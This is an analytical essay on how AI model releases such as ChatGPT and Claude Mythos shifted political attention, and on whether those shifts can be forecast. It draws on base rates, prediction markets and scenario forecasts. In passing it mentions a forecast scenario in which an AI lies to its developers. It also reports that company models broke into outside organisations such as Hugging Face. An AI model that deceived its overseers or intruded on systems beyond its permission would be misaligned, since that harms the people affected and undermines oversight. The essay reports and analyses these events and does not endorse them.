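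A more basic objection is that releases speed up the race. Google hurried its products because of ChatGPT, and every company that rushes shortens the time that gradual release was supposed to provide. OpenAI could answer that a rival would have started the race anyway, as its executives believed that November.

### Restriction as a protection and as an argument

OpenAI said it held back GPT-2 to prevent misuse, and Anthropic gave the same reason for restricting Claude Mythos. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the fallout from AI's hacking abilities could be severe, and it restricted the model to give defenders a head start. The length of that head start is uncertain. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Washington think tank Stimson Center, cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed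 ones by six to nine months. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. But it objects to restricting models routinely, arguing that an open model with the same abilities will arrive within a year and that money spent on limiting access doesn't speed up software repairs.

A safeguard can also protect the company that imposes it. When a user asked Fable 5 something that Anthropic classed as risky in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system passed the question to an older model and told the user. It also switched to an older model in cases of suspected distillation, the training of a smaller model on a stronger one's answers, but did not tell the user. Distillation threatens Anthropic's business at least as much as public safety. The secrecy angered researchers, and on 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic apologised and began telling users about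 those switches too.

Anthropic has openly used Mythos to argue for new laws. On 10 June, the day after Fable's release, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos Preview was perhaps the most emblematic evidence of AI's power and risks, and that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of global strategic consequence. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 most policymakers saw only what AI could do at the time, which looked like another consumer app, and nobody could say exactly what form the dangers would take. Anthropic had therefore campaigned for transparency laws, including California's SB 53 in 2025. Amodei argued that the risks had now arrived and that laws requiring only disclosure were no longer enough.

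The company published draft legislation with the essay and promised substantial money to support it. Models above a threshold of computing power would need independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei compared the system to the approval of new aircraft. In Kingdon's terms, he was a policy entrepreneur attaching his proposal to an event, though unusually his own company had produced the event.

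This is good evidence that Anthropic used Mythos to influence policy in June, but weaker evidence about why it announced the model in April. Fortune had already reported the model's existence in March, so Anthropic could no longer stay silent. But Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *How Anthropic Courted Trump* (2026) that a company can restrict a model without publicising it, by giving it to a few partners and saying very little. Anthropic could reply that hospitals and banks outside the partnership also needed to know what was coming. That justifies a warning, but it doesn't require comparing other models with Mythos in later releases, as Alberto says the company did.

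### When the government sees the model first

Trump's June order only invited companies to show the government their models early. But Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, reports that critics think none of the largest companies could safely ignore it, partly because business customers might refuse a model that had not been through federal review.

Review takes away some of a company's control over its launch date. Once a company has submitted its model, it can't easily launch a week early to upstage a competitor's conference, unless it skips the review or has left extra time in its schedule. Officials can also ask for a smaller release, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer. The export controls placed on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after their launch showed that the government could end a release entirely.

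When the government reviews a model before release, officials may react to it weeks before the public hears of it. If a regression of political attention dates the event to the public launch, it would count that reaction as part of the earlier trend. Review also lets the government make the announcement itself, and in December 2026 it did so before the companies had explained anything.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

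Anthropic had published a related result without such precautions. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. Neither attack affected any system in use. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), outsiders could easily check the HAWK attack by running the code against a weaker version of the scheme and seeing whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify such a result, but experts still have to judge whether the theorem proved is the right one.

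In the week beginning 30 November, the public learned of two further findings and confused them. The dates below come mostly from *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack by unreleased models on encryption standards built for the quantum era; independent cryptographers call it impractical |
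| Wednesday 2 December | The NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, tells the most sensitive networks to speed up their move to those same standards; eight technology companies support it |
| The same day | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| Saturday 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement; the White House circulates it with one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence |

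Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said these weaknesses were different from Monday's findings and did not affect the new standards. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement did not name the algorithms or give the methods or exact dates of discovery. Both companies said they would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

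*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) explains that because the research was secret, outsiders could not tell whether the findings only weakened the mathematics behind current encryption or broke it. Without that information, people online predicted that banks and much of the internet would be exposed within days or weeks. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. By Saturday an American official was assuring reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

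Of the four motives, preventing misuse explains this case best. Anthropic gave full details in July, when the attacks threatened nothing in use, and withheld them in December, when the attacks concerned encryption that people rely on. A company that mainly wanted publicity would have gained more from the December finding and would probably not have let the NSA announce it first. Moving two companies' own systems years ahead of schedule would also be an expensive way to get publicity.

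The companies' statement made a political argument against regulation. They wrote that other countries also have laboratories, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They wanted to counter existing calls for limits on such research. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, so the claim doesn't rest on the companies' word alone, though everyone else has to rely on the two governments.

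### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Critics of these announcements, mostly on the American right, think the alarm is a business strategy. Platformer quotes David Sacks accusing the industry's doomsayers of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In Paris in 2025, JD Vance more mildly suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings As Regulation Debate Erupts* (Prior, 2026) reports that several House Republicans took up the accusation in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's warning.

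The accusation combines four claims, and they are not equally strong.

Some critics say the companies exaggerate the danger. This is now hard to maintain about hacking. Mythos's partners confirmed thousands of flaws, and the NSA used the model. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI attacks on advanced systems were "not years" but months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies signed a similar letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), although some of them sell security products. The critics' best evidence is GPT-5.5, which had hacking abilities close to those of Mythos. OpenAI gave it an ordinary public release, and Alberto wrote in June that no known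 security problem had followed. Exaggeration is harder to rule out in claims about human extinction, because nobody can confirm them by running code.

Another claim is that companies profit from alarm about their models. Alberto writes that Anthropic has made "the bull case and the bear case identical". If a technology is powerful enough to be dangerous, governments have a reason to regulate it and investors have a reason to buy shares in the company that makes it. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time. The usual reply is that Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos and let partners use it for free. But the company lost few sales if White House officials were right that it lacked the computing capacity to serve many more customers, which Anthropic denied. ChatGPT is an exception, since Altman thought that attention from regulators would hurt OpenAI and tried to calm things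 down.

The third claim, that the rules would hurt competitors, has more support than the companies' defenders usually admit. Mandatory testing costs about the same for a company with a hundred customers as for one with a million, so it is a heavier burden on the smaller one. The rules would be harder still on developers of open models, because Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release, and these developers cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. On 24 July the head of Nvidia published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft, but not Anthropic. Brad Knott, a North Carolina Republican, said he distrusted large companies that want to use the government "to suppress competition".

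Amodei's proposal would exempt models below a computing-power threshold, which would protect small start-ups but not a mid-sized company trying to catch up. California's transparency law, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic.

The last claim is that the companies raise the alarm because it benefits them. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, argued that anyone "crying gloom and doom" could stop the work in their own company, "so there's something else going on there". The standard answer is that a company that stops alone loses its place to others and changes nothing, which is why the laboratories ask for rules that bind everyone. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* favours an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development when needed, but in the same document the company plans to automate much of its own research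 by March 2028. Downing's argument doesn't prove bad faith, but a company that wants the world to be able to slow down needs to explain why it is hurrying.

Defenders also point out that the company that made the announcement was the first to be regulated. Two days after Amodei's essay, the Commerce Department put export controls only on Anthropic's models. Yann LeCun thought Amodei deserved it. Just Security reports that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature" but called the controls a significant escalation in the politicisation of AI. The episode is weaker evidence about motive than either side suggests, because a plan to capture the regulator can fail and a sincere warning can lead to a rule its author dislikes.

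Incident reports are better evidence of companies' sincerity because they are an unlikely way to advertise. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations. Such reports also persuaded some Republicans. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chairs the House task force on AI, cited recent "warning shots" and said the sooner Congress could act, the better.

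Alberto says he does not doubt Anthropic's honesty, but the accusation matters even if the company is sincere, because people can believe in a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits them. Legislators would do better to check the danger with outside experts, as the Treasury and the NSA could with Mythos, and save most of their suspicion for how the rules are drafted.

### Testing for political timing

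If companies time their releases to influence politics, the releases should fall near political events more often than chance would produce. Chance produces quite a lot. Suppose that there are 12 relevant policy events a year, such as major hearings, votes and summits, and that a release counts as "near" one if it comes within three days either side. Each event then covers seven days. If the events are spread at random, the probability that a given release falls near at least one of them is

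1 − (1 − 7/365)^12 ≈ 0.21

About 21 per cent of releases, or 6 in 30, would fall near a policy event even if companies ignored the political calendar, so only a higher share would be evidence that they time releases around it. With 30 releases, 10 or more would fall near a policy event by chance about 7 or 8 per cent of the time, and 11 or more about 3 per cent, so a researcher who wanted reasonable confidence should look for at least 11. Even if companies' timing raised the true share to 40 per cent, this test would miss the effect about 30 per cent of the time.

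OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, one day after the British government promised a taskforce on foundation models in its review of foreign and defence policy. The release counts as a hit, but it was a coincidence, and nobody thinks OpenAI timed it for the review. DeepSeek R1, released on the day of Trump's inauguration, is also a hit, and people do find its timing suspicious. ChatGPT came out five days after China adopted its rules on synthetic media, two days too late to count as a hit.

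The list of policy events should include only those publicly scheduled before the release, because a hearing called in response to a model is an effect of the release and can't explain its date. The researcher should also fix the list and the three-day margin before looking at the releases, to avoid widening the margin until the result looks interesting. Companies and legislatures are both less active in August and at Christmas, which pushes releases and hearings into the same months and raises the hit rate expected by chance above 21 per cent. To correct for this, the researcher could move each release a few weeks earlier or later within the same season and count the hits again. The day of the week needs no correction, because every seven-day window contains each day once.

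The same calculation works for rivals' launches. If 15 of 30 releases fell near rivals' launches and 7 fell near policy events, competition would explain the dates much better than politics.

An excess still wouldn't identify which releases a company had timed. For that, a researcher would need planning documents that show when a company moved a release date and why. Companies rarely publish these, though lawsuits sometimes force them to disclose them. Musk's case against OpenAI has already put Toner's testimony and Brockman's private journal before a jury. But the companies behind the December cryptography findings have withheld the dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot tell how long they waited to announce the findings or why.

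## Can the shifts be forecast?

Outsiders can seldom tell why a company released a model when it did, and they have even less to go on when guessing the date of the next release. Someone who wants to predict a sudden shift in political attention to AI needs that date and more besides. An AI system has to gain a new ability, and somebody has to show it. Politicians have to notice, and then they have to act. Each of these forecasts assumes that the one before came true, so the chance of the whole sequence is a product:

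P(shift) = P(shown) × P(noticed, given shown) × P(acted on, given noticed)

Small errors in the three estimates compound when the estimates are multiplied. If a forecaster puts them at 90, 50 and 30 per cent, the overall probability is 13.5 per cent. If each estimate is 10 points too high, the true figure is about 6 per cent, and if each is 10 points too low, it is 24 per cent.

The forecasts also get harder in that order. Researchers measure AI abilities every few months, so a forecaster can at least extend a trend. Whether politicians notice depends on who can use the system and what else is in the news. OpenAI's own staff misjudged how popular ChatGPT would be, and DeepSeek R1 went almost unnoticed in Washington for a week. Whether politicians act can depend on one person's mood. In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of his AI order hours before it was due, and in June he signed a weaker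 one. Each step also has fewer past cases to learn from, since companies have released hundreds of models and politicians have reacted strongly to a handful.

### Forecasts of ability

Before 2016, experts disagreed widely about when a computer would beat the best Go players. David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had an excellent record of forecasting computer chess. He won a bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he correctly predicted that a program would first win a match against the world chess champion in 1997, as Deep Blue did. For Go, he had been predicting around 2035. He wrote "Well, I was wrong" in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*, a month before the match in Seoul.

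Levy had reasoned that strong Go players often cannot explain why a move is good, so programmers would have nothing to write down. That was true, but AlphaGo did not need explanations because it learned from positions in recorded games. Levy had predicted the progress of a method that was then replaced. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, guessed in 2014 that it would take perhaps ten more years. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of poker, said in early 2015 that it would take five at most. Bowling was right, but nobody could have known in advance which expert to believe.

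A public forecast did better, though it came late. *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, drew a combined forecast of 90 per cent from 131 people, and AlphaGo won. The question was open from 22 December 2015 to 1 March 2016. In January, DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had already beaten a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, so the final 90 per cent is little evidence of foresight.

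The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its models become able to do AI research themselves. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI. The group found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the pace it had predicted. The *AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent project, follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In April 2026 it classed 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 13 as "emerging" and only 4 as behind, yet the project also reports that most of the predictions about capabilities are running late. Some of the late ones are presumably classed as "emerging", so the headline figure depends a good deal on the labels.

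The scenario's most politically relevant prediction was about hacking, and it got the mechanism right. It predicted that training a model to write code and browse the web would also make it a good hacker, which is how Anthropic explained the abilities of Claude Mythos. The timing is harder to score. The tracker compares Mythos with a model that the scenario places in early 2027 and concludes that the ability arrived about a year early. But the passage about training describes an earlier model, which the scenario places in late 2025, so by that passage Mythos was a few months late.

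### Forecasts of the reaction

Kokotajlo has been forecasting in this form since his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", which he graded himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). More than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted chatbots with huge numbers of users and then assistants that work on their own, in the right order and at about the right time. He also predicted a fight over chip exports to China, but dated it two years too late.

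The essay's political forecasts were less accurate. It predicted that by 2026 a flood of AI propaganda would split the public into ideological camps, each with its own technology. Kokotajlo said he had "basically missed" on this, although he also thinks the propaganda might be having effects that nobody has measured. One self-graded essay is a small sample, but its errors are in the areas that should be harder to forecast.

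*AI 2027* has a similar mixture. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares the scenario with events up to April 2026. FutureSearch's staff worked on the scenario's timelines and found the story far-fetched at the time, so the company's change of mind carries some weight.

| What the scenario describes | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early 2026: the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with the leading AI company | Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025; by spring 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk |
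| 2027: people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the company | The government tried to cut off a whole company, and a judge blocked the designation |
| The government threatens to use the Defense Production Act to pool AI resources | The Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic remove safeguards |
| The company reassures the government that its model will refuse malicious requests | Anthropic warned the government about its model |
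| A leak reveals that an AI has been lying to its developers, and there is a public outcry | By autumn 2026 the main alarms had come from companies' own disclosures and from an employee who resigned |

FutureSearch treats the second row as a match because in both cases commitment to safety came to look like disloyalty. That is generous, because the scenario got the parties to the quarrel wrong, though it did foresee a quarrel between safety and national security, which many people in early 2025 did not. The fourth row matters more for whether the shifts can be forecast. In the scenario, officials learn of the danger despite the company, whereas in 2026 they reacted when they did mainly because of a company's briefings and publicity.

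*AI 2027 vs. Reality*, a spring 2026 scorecard, reached almost the opposite conclusion. It rated the public and political response as more than 12 months behind the scenario because no major incident had yet shifted attention. Trump signed his order on frontier models that June, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

In September 2026 Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028, and asked the government to make them use less of their computing power for trying (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). He is therefore part of the political process that he is forecasting. If senators act as he predicts, some of the credit may belong to his lobbying rather than his foresight.

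Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, forecasts politics directly. In early 2026, his *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (Leicht, 2026) predicted deadlock in Congress until the November midterm elections, a brief chance to pass a law once the new Congress had settled in, and then a presidential primary season in which both parties would rather campaign on AI than compromise. He reasoned that Democrats had no reason to hurry, because they could probably get better terms in 2027 for any law they could get in 2026.

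Leicht was right about Congress. In June the journalist Shakeel Hashim likewise wrote, of a House bill he rather liked, that Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the elections (Hashim, *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). But Leicht had also expected that "not much else will happen in policy until the midterms", and the June order and the export controls on Anthropic's models proved him wrong. He had based his forecast on Congress, whose calendar is public, but Mythos prompted action by the executive branch, which did not need votes.

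He repeated the forecast in August, in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, adding that he wouldn't be surprised if the midterms were fairly quiet on AI. A few weeks later, Jacob Coxon issued his warning and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. The campaign was louder than he expected, though no law followed. He also thinks members will enter 2027 feeling that they cannot face another election having done nothing. That bolder part of his forecast is still open, and anyone can check it by the end of the year.

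Hashim's newsletter that week also promoted his column arguing that Trump's order had been inevitable. Perhaps it was, but a prediction would have been useful in March, and it is hard to find anyone who made one then.

### Markets and crowd forecasts on AI laws

Crowd forecasts have the advantage of defining in advance what would count as the event happening. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* was a question about whether binding federal rules on AI would become law before 1 January 2026. The final crowd forecast was 1 per cent, and no such law passed.

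That is an accurate forecast, but anyone who assumes that Congress will pass nothing would have matched it, and would do as well in most years. The question's rules are more instructive, because they excluded executive orders and new agency regulations under existing law. If the same question had covered 2026, neither Trump's June order nor the export controls would have changed the answer from "no", so forecasters could have answered correctly and still missed the shift.

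Three later markets were due to resolve around New Year 2027. In early June 2026, about a day after Trump signed his order, ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, which copies prices from the exchange Kalshi, showed 17 per cent. ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed 9 per cent on Polymarket at the same time. In March, the price on Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* implied a 24 per cent chance of a law overriding state rules on AI. Traders evidently did not expect the alarm over Mythos to produce legislation. The prices are rough, though, because about $7,000 had changed hands in the Kalshi market since it opened, and $31 on that June day, while Manifold's users bet with play money.

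### Whether only a disaster moves governments

A popular forecast in AI safety is that governments will do nothing serious until AI causes a catastrophe. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said, according to NDTV, that the head of an AI company had told him privately that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would be the best case, because it "would get governments to regulate". Fortune (2026) quotes Russell at the same summit accusing governments of "a total dereliction of duty".

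Seven weeks later Anthropic announced Mythos, and governments acted although nobody had been hurt. American officials warned the banks and began work on an order. Britain's AI Security Institute published its own tests of the model within six days, and two days after that ministers sent an open letter to business leaders (Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos*). So the strong form of the prediction, that nothing happens without a disaster, is false. There was already evidence against it, because the EU and China had both adopted binding rules on AI by 2024 without a disaster prompting them.

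A narrower prediction, that Washington would pass no binding law on the most powerful models without a catastrophe, had not been contradicted by early October, when both chambers of Congress had stopped work for the elections. The United States had responded to Mythos with a voluntary framework and a set of export controls that lasted 18 days. The prediction has not been confirmed either, because there has been no catastrophe to compare with.

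*Warning Shots*, a post from the summer of 2026, argues that the usual comparisons with past disasters are misleading. Politicians could wait for most disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but with AI they might be. It also notes that governments grasped the importance of nuclear weapons before seeing one explode. One reader replied that most people's beliefs are emotional and change only when something visceral happens, though a vivid enough story might also change them. The response to Mythos doesn't fully support either view. Officials acted on a technical report rather than a visceral event, but the report was about bank computers, not the end of the world.

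Knowing the size of a coming disaster would not be enough to forecast its political effect. At a conference in June, Simon MacDougall of the data company ZoomInfo said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation", and named timing, press reaction and the way shocks combine as other factors (Bracy 2026, *AI risks are here*). The panel he introduced discussed cyberattacks, harm to children and failures in banking or other infrastructure. The last two could happen without any new AI capability, so the next surge of attention might come from a chatbot that an ordinary company has been running for years.

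### A base rate

Where detailed forecasts fail, a forecaster can fall back on counting. Four demonstrations between March 2016 and December 2026 produced sudden shifts in political attention somewhere: AlphaGo, ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos. That is 4 in 10.75 years, or 0.37 a year. If shifts arrive at random at a constant rate r, the chance of at least one in the next year is

1 − e^(−r) = 1 − e^(−0.37) ≈ 0.31

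Counting only from ChatGPT's launch gives three shifts in four years, or 0.75 a year, which implies a 53 per cent chance of at least one in a given year. Both forecasts use the same list, so the choice of window alone changes the result by 22 percentage points.

Both windows also start on the day of a shift, which guarantees that each contains at least one. A fairer count would leave out that first shift.

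| Window | Shifts counted | Chance of another within a year |
|---|---|---|
| From AlphaGo, March 2016 | 4 | 31% |
| The same, leaving out AlphaGo | 3 | 24% |
| From ChatGPT, November 2022 | 3 | 53% |
| The same, leaving out ChatGPT | 2 | 39% |

Four events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if the rate is constant, a standard 95 per cent interval for it runs from about 0.10 to 0.95 events a year, which implies a 10 to 61 per cent chance of at least one event in a given year.

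The list itself is a bigger problem, because people remember these events for the reaction they caused, and nobody defined beforehand what would count as a shift. AlphaGo is on the list because of the reaction in Seoul, but it drew little attention in Washington, so a forecast for the United States alone should drop it. The cryptography findings of December 2026 might belong on the list, which would raise the first row to 37 per cent. To avoid these arguments, a forecaster would have to fix a test in advance, for example that within 30 days of a company's announcement a head of government speaks about the system by name, or legislators from two parties introduce bills that cite it.

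The shifts may also be coming faster. The gaps between the four were about 80, 26 and 14 months. If the rate were constant, every order of those gaps would be equally likely, and they would shrink each time in one case out of six, so this is only weak evidence of acceleration. Extending the pattern would have put the next shift between the end of August and early December 2026, which happens to be when Coxon's warning and the cryptography findings came, but three gaps fit many patterns, which would give very different dates.

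Shifts may also become less frequent, because a shift is a jump above the usual level of attention, and that level has been rising since 2022. Legislators who discuss AI every week are less likely to be startled by it. Based on these figures, a one-in-three chance of a shift in any given year is a reasonable starting estimate, though it is not a measurement.

### News volume and later laws

Another approach is to look for early signs in the news. Sheshadri and Singh (2019), in *The public and legislative impact of hyperconcentrated topic news*, tested whether heavy coverage of a subject comes before federal laws on it. They counted New York Times and Guardian articles by year and measured how alike they were. They called a year "hyperconcentrated" if it had many articles that closely resembled one another. In 2013, for example, articles on surveillance rose by 282 per cent, and 31 of the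 48 were mainly about Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents on American spying. In 2015, Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which limited some of that spying.

They then ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series improve predictions of another. They found eight cases between 1991 and 2016, seven American and one British, in which concentrated news helped to predict legislation. Mentions of the same subjects in party platforms did not help to predict it. The news periods lasted at least a year, so a few days of headlines would not have counted.

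The study has a serious gap for forecasters because Sheshadri and Singh began with laws that had passed, kept the subjects that showed a surge in news, and did not collect surges that led to no law. Their results therefore bear on how often a surge precedes a law, but a forecaster needs to know how often a surge is followed by one. *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (Sheshadri, Hang and Singh, 2018), an earlier version of the work, reported that concentrated news came before about 42 per cent of federal legislation, a figure absent from the main text of the published article. Even if that figure is right, it is not the share of news surges that are followed by a law.

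The data are also thin, with annual series that cover between 3 and 12 years before each law. The measure of legislation is partly improvised. For children's online privacy, the year of the main law gets a score of 10, and every other year gets a score equal to the number of relevant press statements by the responsible agency. Coverage of that subject peaked in 1998, the year the law passed, so journalists may have been writing about the bill. Sheshadri and Singh acknowledge that they cannot rule out such reverse causation and did not model other causes.

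AI would be a good test outside their sample. News coverage jumped more than sixfold after ChatGPT, and much of it was about one product. The Take It Down Act of 2025 bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. If it counts, a federal law followed ChatGPT in two and a half years. If only a law on AI systems themselves counts, no federal law had passed by early October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT.

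### Windows on the calendar

Kingdon thought that some policy windows open on a schedule. Elections bring in new people, budgets come round every year, and laws that expire need renewing. Other windows open when something unexpected happens, as with demonstrations, at least for the officials who have to respond to them. Leicht could name the early 2027 window a year ahead because it is a scheduled one.

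Unexpected events and scheduled legislation can work together. Congress passes a defence act every year, and members attach other proposals to it. A ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems became law this way in December 2025, eleven months after the DeepSeek scare. A version of the Deepfake Report Act also became law as part of an annual defence act. In both cases an event prompted the proposal, and the annual act gave members a way to pass it. Forecasters can predict when Congress will next be able to legislate on a shock, even if they can't predict the shock itself.

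A proposal can fail even when there is a larger bill to attach it to. Leicht recounts that the White House's allies tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the same defence act in autumn 2025 and failed because a few influential legislators objected.

### Preparation instead of prediction

Given this record, some researchers think governments should stop trying to predict what will happen. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that nobody can rank AI risks accurately, because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude, but that a government can work out what it must be able to do in a wide range of crises. Britain has begun to do this for emergencies in general. It still ranks risks by likelihood and impact, but it now also tests whether the state as a whole could respond.

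Preparation also means matching each policy to a signal that officials can observe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using capability demonstrations to inform security rules and measured changes in jobs and wages to trigger labour policies. Under such a scheme, a hacking demonstration would lead to a planned review rather than a debate about whether to hold one.

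Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, explain why improvising may work less well next time. Mythos was fairly easy to handle because software companies could repair flaws within weeks if they got access to the model first. A model that helped people make biological weapons would require vaccines, monitoring and stockpiles, which take far longer to put in place. A dangerous model that anyone can download cannot be recalled. They want the government to hire technical staff now and write standards for testing open models, so that it has options other than a ban when a model causes alarm.

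For people outside government, preparing mostly means having a text ready. The usual evidence for this is three American crises, which gabsherm describes in the post on pre-positioning.

In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury sent it a three-page bill. Treasury staff had already put the idea on paper in a longer outline that April, though the three-page bill was written in September, not months before the crash as the post claims. The draft secured the sum and the speed, but preparation did not stop most of the content from changing. The House voted down the first version, Congress passed a far longer one with oversight bodies and limits on executive pay, and within two weeks the Treasury was using the money to buy shares in banks instead of the bad assets the programme was named after.

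The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, whose work fed into the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, had made more than 80 recommendations before the SolarWinds hack. According to gabsherm, roughly 80 per cent of them were in force within five years. The window lasted more than a year, though. The hack became public in December 2020, and Congress passed the law in March 2022 as part of that year's budget law, after a ransomware attack had also shut a major fuel pipeline. Congress had also created the commission, which included serving members. In all three crises, as gabsherm concedes, the text that was adopted came from people inside government, which is a problem for outside advocates who hope to copy the method.

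The Patriot Act, the third example, is also the main objection. Its drafters were well prepared, but Congress had little time to read the bill before passing it in 2001. One section later became the legal basis for bulk collection of millions of Americans' phone records. The public learned of this from Snowden's documents in 2013, and the Freedom Act ended it in 2015, fourteen years after the original law passed.

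Making policy in a hurry does not favor good policy. Leicht expects the pressure in 2027 to come from a sense that something must be done, and fears that Congress will override state laws in exchange for weak or irrelevant rules. He advises advocates to work out the best version of whatever bill legislators already want, on jobs or child safety, because a clever proposal added to it will be the first thing cut. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think officials were already close to overreaching in May 2026, when Kevin Hassett compared AI models to drugs that need approval before sale.

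Some groups are also better able to prepare than others. By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered lobbyists work on AI at the federal level, and industry has hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on politics. If the text that is ready gets adopted, it will often be industry's. That is a reason for safety groups to write their own drafts early, but an early draft may address the wrong problem. A text written in 2026 to deal with hacking may be the only one available when the next shock is about something else.
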